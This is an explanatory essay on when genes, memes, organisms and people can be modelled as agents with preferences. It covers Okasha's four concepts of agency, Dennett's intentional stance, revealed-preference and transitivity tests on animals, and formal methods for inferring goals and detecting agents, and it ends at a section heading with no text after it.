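# When genes, memes and people can be treated as agents with preferences

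## What it means to treat something as an agent with preferences

Biologists, economists and philosophers often describe a thing as an agent, meaning that it chooses among options in pursuit of a goal. They describe people and animals this way, and some also apply the description to genes and ideas, which have no minds. The philosopher of science Samir Okasha calls the biological version of this agential thinking. In the usual case, according to the University of Bristol's summary of his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a biologist treats an evolved organism as if it were pursuing a goal such as survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies for reaching that goal.

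One of Okasha's examples is a female rat that kills an injured or malformed pup. In an interview on the Big Biology podcast, *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, he says a biologist might explain the killing by saying that the mother knows the pup will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it.

The same behaviour can also be described without saying that the rat knows or wants anything. Suppose some rats in the past inherited a tendency to kill such pups and others did not. A mother with the tendency used fewer resources on young that were going to die anyway, so she had more for the rest of the litter or the next one, and more of her descendants survived. Over many generations the tendency spread.

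Biologists distinguish the proximate cause of a behaviour, the mechanism at work in the animal, from its ultimate cause, the reason the behaviour evolved. The second description of the rat gives the ultimate cause. The first sounds like a claim about the proximate cause, even when the biologist means it as shorthand for the second, and Okasha grants that this way of talking seems likely to cause confusion.

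The evidence from real rats does not fit either description neatly. In *Cannibalistic traits observed in rats treated with a teratogen*, Schardein, Petrere and colleagues (1978) gave rats a substance that causes malformations in embryos, and found that mothers ate malformed pups in preference to apparently normal ones. A later paper, *Foetal Loss and Enhanced Fertility Observed in Mice*, gives Schardein's rates: mothers killed and ate 21% of live malformed pups and 3% of live normal ones, and ate 63% of stillborn malformed pups and 19% of stillborn normal ones. The stillborn figures are hard to explain as a mother saving resources, since a dead pup will not drink any more of her milk. She may just be reacting to a smell or a shape. Schardein and colleagues did not know the cause, but suspected a hormone imbalance in the mothers.

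Even the word "kills" needs checking, because adult mice also eat pups that have already died. Some earlier researchers had inferred killing only because a pup had disappeared between two cage checks. *All the Pups We Cannot See*, a video study of laboratory mice, covered 950 births and found seven clear cases of an adult killing a pup and 13 more probable ones.

### Basic terms

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. An observer may infer a preference from something's choices, or attribute one to it to explain its behavior. A preference does not have to be a conscious wish.

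A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If a butterfly prefers laying its eggs on nettle to thistle, and on thistle to grass, the function could assign these plants 3, 2 and 1. It could also assign them 90, 10 and 0, because only the order matters for a simple ranking. No such numbers exist for a butterfly that prefers nettle to thistle, thistle to grass and grass to nettle, so a utility function can describe choices only if they meet certain consistency conditions.

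A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that can influence the offspring's traits. Alleles are alternative versions of a gene. Genes are the standard example of a replicator, which is something that further copies are made from. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a cultural counterpart, the meme, which is a tune, catchphrase or other unit of culture that people pass on by imitation or communication.

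Fitness is expected reproductive success, suitably measured. For social behaviour, biologists often use inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives. Natural selection occurs, without anyone doing the selecting, when inherited differences between individuals lead to differences in fitness. Variants with higher fitness then tend to become more common.

### Four concepts of an agent

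Okasha separates four established meanings of the word "agent". The least demanding is the minimal agent, which is anything that does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a rat that moves its paw to press a lever has done something, but if an experimenter moves the paw, the rat has done nothing. Dretske's reason is that the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat in the first case and outside it in the second. Hearts, cells and swimming bacteria all count as minimal agents by this test. A species does not, although people talk of species "going" extinct, because extinction is only the death of all its members.

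The term "intelligent agent" comes from artificial intelligence research, where it covers anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. The simplest agents follow fixed rules of the form "if this, then that". More complex ones learn, plan ahead or work towards a goal, and can do so without any mental picture of the goal. Almost every organism is an intelligent agent in this sense, as are many cells and the vertebrate immune system.

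Economists define a rational agent as one whose choices maximise its utility. They mean only that the agent's choices are consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising something, whatever goes on inside it.

The intentional agent is the concept philosophers use, and it is the strictest of the four. Such an agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions, and it has its goal in mind.

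Here is how a thermostat, a bacterium, a gene, a meme and a person fare when the terms apply literally.

| | Minimal | Intelligent | Rational | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Bacterium | Yes, with some dissent | Yes | Disputed | No, for Okasha |
| Gene | No | No | No | No |
| Meme | No | No | No | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

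A thermostat is a stock example of an intelligent agent, but it is doubtful as a rational one because it hardly has any options to rank. A bacterium swimming towards oxygen shows flexible, goal-directed behaviour, but Okasha sees no need to suppose that it has beliefs about where the oxygen is. The philosopher Tyler Burge would define even minimal agency strictly enough to exclude bacteria. It is also unclear whether bacteria choose. Okasha is willing to say that microbes make decisions, but animals with nervous systems provide clearer cases of choice, such as birds choosing mates.

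Insects are harder to classify. In the Big Biology interview, Okasha first excludes all invertebrates from the intentional class. Marty Martin, one of the hosts, objects that bees adapt their nests to their conditions, and cites experiments by the bee researcher Lars Chittka. Okasha then says the question is empirical and that he would not insist on limiting the class to vertebrates.

Okasha is firmer about genes. He says that, literally, they fit none of the four concepts, since DNA is a pretty inert molecule. Robert A. Wilson, in his review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, writes that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour, so the only remaining ground for treating a gene as an agent is that it has adaptations, traits that evolved because they conferred an advantage. Okasha still thinks the metaphor is useful for some genes, chiefly those that spread by harming other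 genes in the same organism. The same reasoning seems to apply to memes, since a tune does nothing until somebody hums it, and the immediate causes of the humming are in the person.

People are the model for the concept of an intentional agent, but they are not a reliable example of a rational agent because, as Wilson notes, their behaviour often breaks the norms of rational choice theory. An insect that chooses consistently could therefore be a rational agent in the economist's sense even when a person is not.

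Other writers use the same words differently. Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, assigns goal-directed agency to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals, rational agency to early apes and shared agency to early humans. Economists use "rational agent" for something that need not have a mind, so a reader who meets the phrase in a paper on animal behaviour has to find out which meaning is intended.

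### Two reasons for calling organisms agents

Some philosophers and biologists think that organisms really are agents, and that agency sets them apart from organs, ecosystems and species. Several of them also want to correct accounts of evolution that attribute everything to genes and ignore the organism. The claim that organisms are agents concerns what they do now, so it would apply equally to an organism built in a laboratory with no evolutionary history.

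Okasha finds the intelligent agent the closest of the four concepts to what these writers have in mind, but he doubts that it explains what makes organisms special, as they want it to. Cells and immune systems are also flexible and goal-directed, so those features cannot be what sets organisms apart. Something like autonomy is missing. He also has some sympathy for biologists who complain that "agency" is a mystical-sounding name for plasticity, an organism's ordinary capacity to develop or behave differently in different conditions.

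He himself is interested in another reason for using the language, which is that it may help a biologist work out why a trait evolved. This does not require the organism to have any psychology. Wilson gives the example of a cactus, whose spines evolved as protection against grazing animals. A biologist can treat the cactus as an agent whose goal is to survive and whose strategy is to have spines, without supposing that it plans anything.

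Which concept of agent is useful depends on how the biologist reasons. A biologist who says that a mother rat "knows" and "wants" things is using the intentional concept as a metaphor. In a mathematical model where an organism picks, from the traits available to it, the one that maximises its fitness, the biologist is using the economist's concept, with fitness in place of utility. One can accept either concept as an aid to thought and still reject the claim that organisms are literally agents in any sense that matters, which is roughly Okasha's position.

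### Evolved things and evolution itself

So far the supposed agent has been something that evolved, such as a rat or a cactus. People also speak of evolution itself as the agent. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Walter Veit, 2021) describes a popular version in which "Mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Darwin described natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the living world, and added that this was only a metaphor.

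Okasha distinguishes type 1 agential thinking, which treats evolved things as agents, from type 2, which treats natural selection itself as an agent. He defends type 1 in certain cases but generally rejects type 2, because natural selection has no foresight or goal. He also thinks type 2 language leads people to take the simplest kind of selection as typical. In that case, the environment stays constant, a population contains a few variants, and the fitness of each variant does not depend on how common it is. The fittest variant then replaces the others, and average fitness rises to a maximum, much as if someone had been trying to raise it.

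Real populations almost never meet those assumptions. For example, a variant may do well only while it is rare. Its advantage shrinks as it spreads, and the population can settle into a mixture in which no variant is best, so the outcome can't be described as an imaginary chooser picking the best variant.

This also matters for type 1 thinking, because if selection does not reliably maximise fitness, a biologist cannot infer that an organism will behave like a fitness-maximiser just because selection has occurred. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that biologists must support that assumption with empirical evidence, since no general theorem establishes it.

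Veit agrees that type 2 thinking probably does more harm than good, though he cites the philosopher Hannah Rubin as a defender. A wider dispute concerns whether agent language misleads even when applied to organisms. Andy Gardner (2019) holds in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that usefulness ultimately justifies a scientific concept, while Veit sets out the dangers of such language in *Agential thinking*.

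### The intentional stance

The best-known defence of treating things as agents comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes the thing will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

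The intentional stance goes further and treats the thing as a rational agent. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for working out what an agent believes and wants. The predictor starts by assuming that the agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests, and that it wants basic things such as survival, food and the absence of pain. A false belief or a self-destructive desire requires a special explanation of how it arose. The predictor also starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, then assumes less rationality as the facts require.

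To show how much this achieves, he imagines a Martian who can predict everything from the motions of particles. A woman answers the telephone, and from her side of the conversation a human listener gathers that someone is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour and will buy wine on the way. The listener predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. The Martian would also miss that a stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and that the market will respond the same way to all of them. Only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see that pattern.

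Dennett applies the stance to people and other mammals, fish, clams and chess computers. It even works a little on lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. Dennett argues that this does not make everything an agent, because the beliefs and desires must help predict what the thing will do. Someone could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, which would fit its staying put. In his view, this gives no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up the psychology to fit. A modeller can check any proposed agent the same way, by asking whether the goal helps predict anything that was not already known.

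Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense, and not just usefully treated as one, if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in abundance. He says we are free to choose whether to take up the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. In *Real Patterns* he compares centres of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both are abstract points, but only the centre of gravity belongs in science.

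This realism has limits. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory views, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. Success with the stance also doesn't prove that the brain contains sentence-like representations matching each belief. He treats that as a separate hypothesis, promising but unproven.

Dennett disagrees with others about the thermostat. Its internal states are barely about temperature, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. As it gains eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its states become more closely tied to warmth and to one particular room. Dennett finds no point in this progression at which real belief begins. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a stricter condition, that attributing a want must unify behaviours that nothing else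 unifies. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

Okasha also needs a distinction that Dennett declines to draw, between things that psychological language describes literally, such as people, and things it describes only metaphorically, such as a cactus. Dennett thinks that sorting real believers from things that are merely useful to treat as believers would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision. He is happy to recommend apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". But Okasha thinks that a psychological account of a plant growing towards the light adds nothing to the mechanistic one, and he takes this as some sign that the psychological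 account is not literally true.

### Two questions for the modeller

Before modelling anything as an agent, a researcher has to decide which sense of "agent" they mean and what the description is for, because these choices determine what would count as evidence.

If a biologist means that the mother rat in the earlier example is an intentional agent, the claim needs evidence about her mind. Researchers would have to test whether she can tell a pup that will die from one that only smells odd, and whether she behaves differently when a pup's prospects improve. If the biologist means only that it helps to reason as if the rat had the goal of saving resources, researchers can leave those questions open. They would instead test whether mothers that kill such pups leave more surviving offspring, and whether their daughters inherit the tendency.

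*Killing behaviors in rodents*, a review by d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues (2026), reports that virtually all female rats that have never given birth kill unfamiliar pups put in front of them, while virtually no mothers do. The experiments in *suppression of infanticide in mother rats* indicate that pregnancy causes this change, before the female has any young to care for. If similar physiology also explained why mothers kill malformed pups, there would be less reason to think that the mother judges the pups' chances. The evolutionary explanation could still be correct, because it doesn't depend on her making that judgement.

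## Testing whether behaviour fits a preference

A claim that an animal prefers one food to another can be wrong because the animal has the opposite preference or because no ranking of the foods fits its choices. Economists have tests for whether any ranking fits. The tests need only a record of what something chose and what else it could have had, so researchers have tried them on worms and slime moulds as well as people.

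### From choices to a utility function

A utility function can represent a ranking of a finite set of options if the ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the chooser either ranks one above the other or ranks them as tied. Transitivity means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B ranks at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

If both conditions hold, we can build the function by assigning each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For the butterfly that prefers nettle to thistle and thistle to grass, nettle gets 3 because it is at least as good as all three plants, thistle gets 2 (itself and grass), and grass gets 1 (only itself).

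The method always works. Suppose A is strictly better than B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so the count for A includes every option in the count for B. It also includes A itself, which the count for B does not, so A gets a higher number. Tied options are at least as good as the same options, so they get the same number. Completeness guarantees that every pair has a winner or a tie, so the numbers never rank options that the chooser hasn't ranked.

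Completeness is hard to test because most experiments force a choice. A student who can't rank a career in law against one in music will still tick a box if the form requires it. Researchers can check for this by slightly improving one option. If the student was indifferent, a small rise in the lawyer's salary should make her prefer law, and if it doesn't, she probably has no ranking of the two. Gaps like this can arise when a person has several motives that each block some changes.

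### The money pump

The usual argument that a rational person's preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Suppose Ann prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. She has an apple, and she pays a trader a penny to swap it for some cherries. She then pays a penny to swap the cherries for a banana, and another to swap the banana for an apple. She now has an apple again but is three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

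This only works if Ann cares enough about each swap to pay for it, keeps the same tastes throughout, and ignores the later offers. If she knows about all three offers, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last offer, so taking the banana means ending up with an apple, and she would rather keep the cherries. She therefore stops after one trade, having paid a penny for something she likes better. Philosophers have designed other sequences of offers to exploit a buyer who thinks ahead, but they still disagree about whether they work.

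The equivalent argument for completeness is weaker. The student might swap a job in law for one in music, and later swap that for a slightly worse job in law. But she can avoid the loss by refusing any job that is worse than one she has already given up.

A money pump also requires someone to offer the trades. An animal with cyclic preferences loses nothing unless its surroundings happen to present the options in an order that leaves it worse off. The argument may give Ann a reason to revise her preferences, but whether people and animals have transitive preferences is an empirical question.

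### A revealed-preference test

Purchases provide a stricter test, because they involve quantities and prices. The economist Paul Samuelson pioneered this approach, called revealed preference, in 1938. Suppose a shopper makes these two purchases:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | 5 | 4 |
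| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | 5 | 4 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket of two apples and a pear and had 1 left over, enough for a third apple. If more fruit is always better, that larger basket is better than Tuesday's. The shopper chose one apple and two pears instead, so Monday's basket must have a higher utility than Tuesday's. On Tuesday the shopper could have bought one apple and three pears for 5, which is better than Monday's basket, but chose Tuesday's basket instead. So Tuesday's basket must also have a higher utility than Monday's, which is a contradiction. No utility function that rises with quantity fits both purchases.

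The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, also covers chains of purchases, in which one basket ranks above another through comparisons with several others. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with quantity fits them all.

Since a single slip is enough to fail, economists often measure how badly someone fails. One common index is the largest fraction of each budget that they can count without producing a contradiction. The shopper above scores 0.8, because the contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink from 5 to 4. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In each problem, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. The average score was about 0.88. A score one standard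 deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, though this correlation doesn't show that consistency caused the extra wealth.

A high score doesn't prove good judgement either. A participant who put everything into the first account every time would get a perfect score of 1, even in problems where the second account paid more at the same odds.

Researchers have also applied GARP to *C. elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm's choices are consistent with maximising utility. The paper also explains that the usual animal experiments can't establish this, because offering one item against another doesn't show whether the animal prefers more of a good thing to less.

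### Choices that vary between occasions

People asked the same question twice often give different answers. Researchers therefore ask many times and commonly treat someone as preferring A to B if they choose A at least half the time. Someone passes the corresponding test, called weak stochastic transitivity, if whenever they prefer A to B and B to C in this sense, they also prefer A to C.

The classic experiment is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. From 18 students he selected eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices, and showed them each pair 20 times. Several tended to choose the bigger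 prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart, so their preferences formed a cycle.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that much of the apparent intransitivity could come from people whose preferences are transitive at every moment but change over time.

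Consider a diner who is equally likely to be in any of three moods:

| Mood | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Soup | Fish | Pasta |
| B | Fish | Pasta | Soup |
| C | Pasta | Soup | Fish |

In each mood, the diner ranks the dishes consistently. But over many evenings, the diner picks soup over fish, fish over pasta, and pasta over soup, each two-thirds of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

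Regenwetter and colleagues instead test a mixture model, in which the chooser draws a transitive ranking at random on each occasion. For any three options X, Y and Z, the model requires that

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

Any transitive ranking that puts X over Y and Y over Z also puts X over Z, so the left side can't exceed 1 for a single ranking or for an average of rankings. The diner gets 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and passes. Someone who chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% and X over Z 60% gets 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and fails, despite passing the older test. With up to five options, the model requires nothing more of such choices than these inequalities.

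*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the model to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Participants chose up to 15 times between each pair of five items, and their preferences fluctuated but were transitive. The choice of test also affects research on the brain. Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues had used a numerical index to identify people with intransitive preferences, then looked for neural signatures of the trait. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that no quantitative model of choice supported the index, and reclassified the participants using both of the tests above.

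Pooling choices creates the same difficulty when the three moods belong to three different diners. *Extracting preference relations from data* points out that a group can show a cycle even though no member has one. An experimenter who combines the choices of many animals may therefore find intransitivity that no individual animal shows.

### Animals that pass and fail

Before counting a passed transitivity test as evidence of a preference, a researcher needs to know how often random choices would pass. Three options make three pairs, and an animal can choose either option in each pair, which gives eight possible patterns. Six of them are transitive, so an animal choosing by coin flip would pass 75% of the time.

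In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of a freshwater fish, 36 of 40 females made transitive choices among three males. Random choices would produce about 30. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but it is much weaker evidence than the 90% rate suggests. Rankings of more options provide better evidence. The worm paper cites an experiment in which male fruit flies' choices among females from ten inbred strains formed a single transitive order. If each choice between two strains were a coin flip, that would happen about once in ten million attempts.

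*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a cycle in which worms preferred the odour trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the pooling explanation and traced the behaviour to effects within single sensory neurons. They had adjusted the doses until they found a combination that reliably produced a cycle, so the result shows that cycles are possible but is little evidence of how common they are. The same species passes a demanding test with foods but fails a basic one with odours, so a claim about its preferences has to specify the options.

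Honeybees and grey jays have also shown intransitive choices between options that differ in two ways. The jays chose between food rewards that varied in size and in how far into a tube the bird had to go. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) presents the results as support for comparative evaluation, in which an animal judges each option against the others on offer instead of giving it a fixed value. But twelve of the bees made choices that fitted both comparative evaluation and fixed values.

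Slime moulds, which have no nervous system, provide a clearer example of comparison. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested both transitivity and the effect of context. Starved moulds chose between a food they liked a lot and one they liked less. When a third food, worse than either, was added, the moulds chose the best food much more often than before, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* Bateson (2002) found that starlings made transitive choices, but that their preference for their favourite option over the runner-up also grew stronger when a third was available. In both cases the favourite stayed the same. These results are consistent with an ordinary ranking, but not with a model that gives each option a fixed value and uses those values to predict how often the organism will choose it.

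An animal that fails such a test may still have a goal. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate transitivity. The options present may indicate what will be available soon, so it can make sense for the animal to value the same food differently depending on what else is on offer. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, attribute some apparent violations to changes in the animal's state. If one version of an experiment leaves starlings hungrier than another, the birds may choose differently while following the same rule.

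### Why passing may mean little

The starling explanation describes the options more finely, treating food for a hungry bird as a different option from food for a full one. This method sets no limit on how finely options can be described. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. An observer can rename the options "tea when coffee is the alternative", "tea when cocoa is the alternative" and so on. Each option then appears in only one choice. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person took and 0 to whatever they refused fits perfectly, but it is useless for predicting what they will do with a new pair.

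Hunger differs from this because a researcher can measure it separately from the starlings' choices. If hunger explains those choices, feeding the birds equally beforehand should remove the inconsistency. A finer description is worth having when it leads to a prediction that could fail.

A constant utility function is an even easier way to fit behaviour. If every outcome has the same value, any behaviour is optimal. A rock and a person picking lottery numbers both maximise this function. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), a paper mainly about groups, notes that such a model makes no false predictions but no substantive ones either. It calls an agent non-trivial only if the agent's way of choosing also differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system. Dennett's lectern fails this condition because it stays put whatever happens.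 The condition is only a minimum, because a constant utility function still fits anything that does change its behaviour.

GARP rules out the constant utility function by assuming that utility rises with quantity. The shopper's purchases can't establish that this is true. The assumption is reasonable for money but less so for pears, since few people want a thousand pears.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

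Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation that fits an agent's behaviour is not enough to infer its preferences if the agent may be irrational.

One way to model a person's behaviour is to divide it into a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns values to what the person might do in each situation, and the planner turns those values into actions, with all the person's skill and biases. Together they produce a policy, which specifies the person's action in every situation. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

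Take a man who misses the same train by a minute every morning. The natural explanation is that he wants to catch it and underestimates the walk. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three odd explanations, which in his case would be:

1. He wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever he wanted.
2. He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always does what he wants.
3. He wants to avoid everything he does, and always picks what he wants least.

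Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's policy. Each odd explanation consists of the policy plus a short instruction, so it is close to the shortest possible. The natural explanation needs further detail about his biases. To explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, for example, an explanation would have to include the size of each effect.

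Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't even determine whether an agent wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Reversing both the values in the reward function and the way the planner uses them leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. An explanation in which a man wants to catch the train is therefore about as simple as one in which he wants to miss it.

The argument assumes that the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation, so watching him for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the odd explanations are among the simplest and reversal adds little complexity. They only conjecture that the natural explanation is more complex, and they support this with evidence about how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about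 what is rational.

People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Anyone who sees the man running for the train will assume that he wants to catch it, and although this is almost certainly right, the assumption comes from the observer.

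### Comparing an agent with a device

A more modest test is whether treating something as an agent explains its behaviour better than a rival account does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into such a calculation. It compares a description of the system as an agent pursuing a goal with a description of it as a device following rules that link inputs to outputs.

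The calculation starts with even odds. It then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under a mixture of many possible devices and under a mixture of many possible agents. The probability that the system is an agent is the agent mixture's share of the total:

P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)].

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could respond only to its last move and the square in front of it. Under the agent explanation, it wanted to reach one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The scores below are the negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

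| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

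For the direct trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.9 makes the agent description roughly 900 times as probable. The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent can be recognised even when it is inefficient. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing it as an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the 64.5 for describing it as a device. Describing it as an agent that could change its goal scored 30.3, the best of the three.

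Under this method, a constant utility function gains nothing over the device description, because a goal that fits every behaviour makes no particular behaviour probable. But the result depends on which explanations are compared. The random triangle has a 92% probability of being a device, although neither description explains it well, because the calculation includes only these two possibilities. The triangle that turned at walls might have had the goal of avoiding them, but the calculation included only the balloons as goals. A biologist using this method would have to include the best mechanistic account of the animal, not just a convenient one.

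Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two further objections. Where only a few behaviours are possible, such as going left or right, describing them by a goal isn't much shorter than listing them. The comparison also considers only what the system actually did, so something in the right place by accident may count as an agent. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, though nobody would say it was trying to reduce the flow of water.

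### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues propose an experiment instead. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone widens the pipe, the rock stays as it is, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit will change them once it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

One example of the test uses a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3.

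The experimenter now changes one thing at a time, with enough repeated trials for the mouse to learn about the change:

- If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start heading left.
- If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, it should also head left, because that now usually takes it to the right.
- If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the ice.

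The last change tests whether the mouse values being on the right-hand square for its own sake or only as a way to get the cheese. If it valued the square for its own sake, it would keep adjusting to the ice even when this didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

A test of the same kind would check whether a mother rat behaves differently when a malformed pup's prospects improve. But an animal that doesn't adapt may not have noticed the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies every decision and goal correctly, but only by assuming that agents always choose the best available action and break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can alter every relevant part of the system. Experiments on real animals won't meet all of these conditions.

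The assumption that agents choose well also lets the method get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A mouse that hates cheese but always picks the wrong direction would adapt exactly as a mouse that loves cheese and always picks the right direction would. The experiment shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on where the cheese is, but to conclude that the mouse wants the cheese, the experimenter has to assume that it is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

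### The choice of a frame

A thermostat shows how much the result depends on what the experimenter counts as the system. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat works as before and makes the room colder still, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent on its own. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

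In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that calling something an agent always involves choices like this. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. In their view, an observer must make a commitment before deciding whether a system meets each condition, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

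The boundary of a system can depend on what it is doing. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Attributing a goal to a system requires a rule for excluding empty goals, since otherwise a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A machine with a fixed rule for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

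Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they also suggest that observers might choose among frames by how well each one predicts or explains. They leave open which principles of choice are defensible. They also argue informally, without defining a frame mathematically or proving their main claim. Even so, they identify a common source of disagreement. Two researchers can agree on everything the thermostat does and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because only one of them has included the designers.

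## Working out what goal an evolved organism appears to pursue

Revealed-preference tests start with behaviour and check whether any goal fits it. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, usually start with the goal. They assume that natural selection has made an animal behave as if it were trying to maximise some measure of reproductive success. They then calculate what the animal should do and compare this with its actual behaviour. The method has had successes, but most population geneticists doubt that theory can justify its assumption, as Birch (2015) explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*.

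### Options, a goal and a prediction

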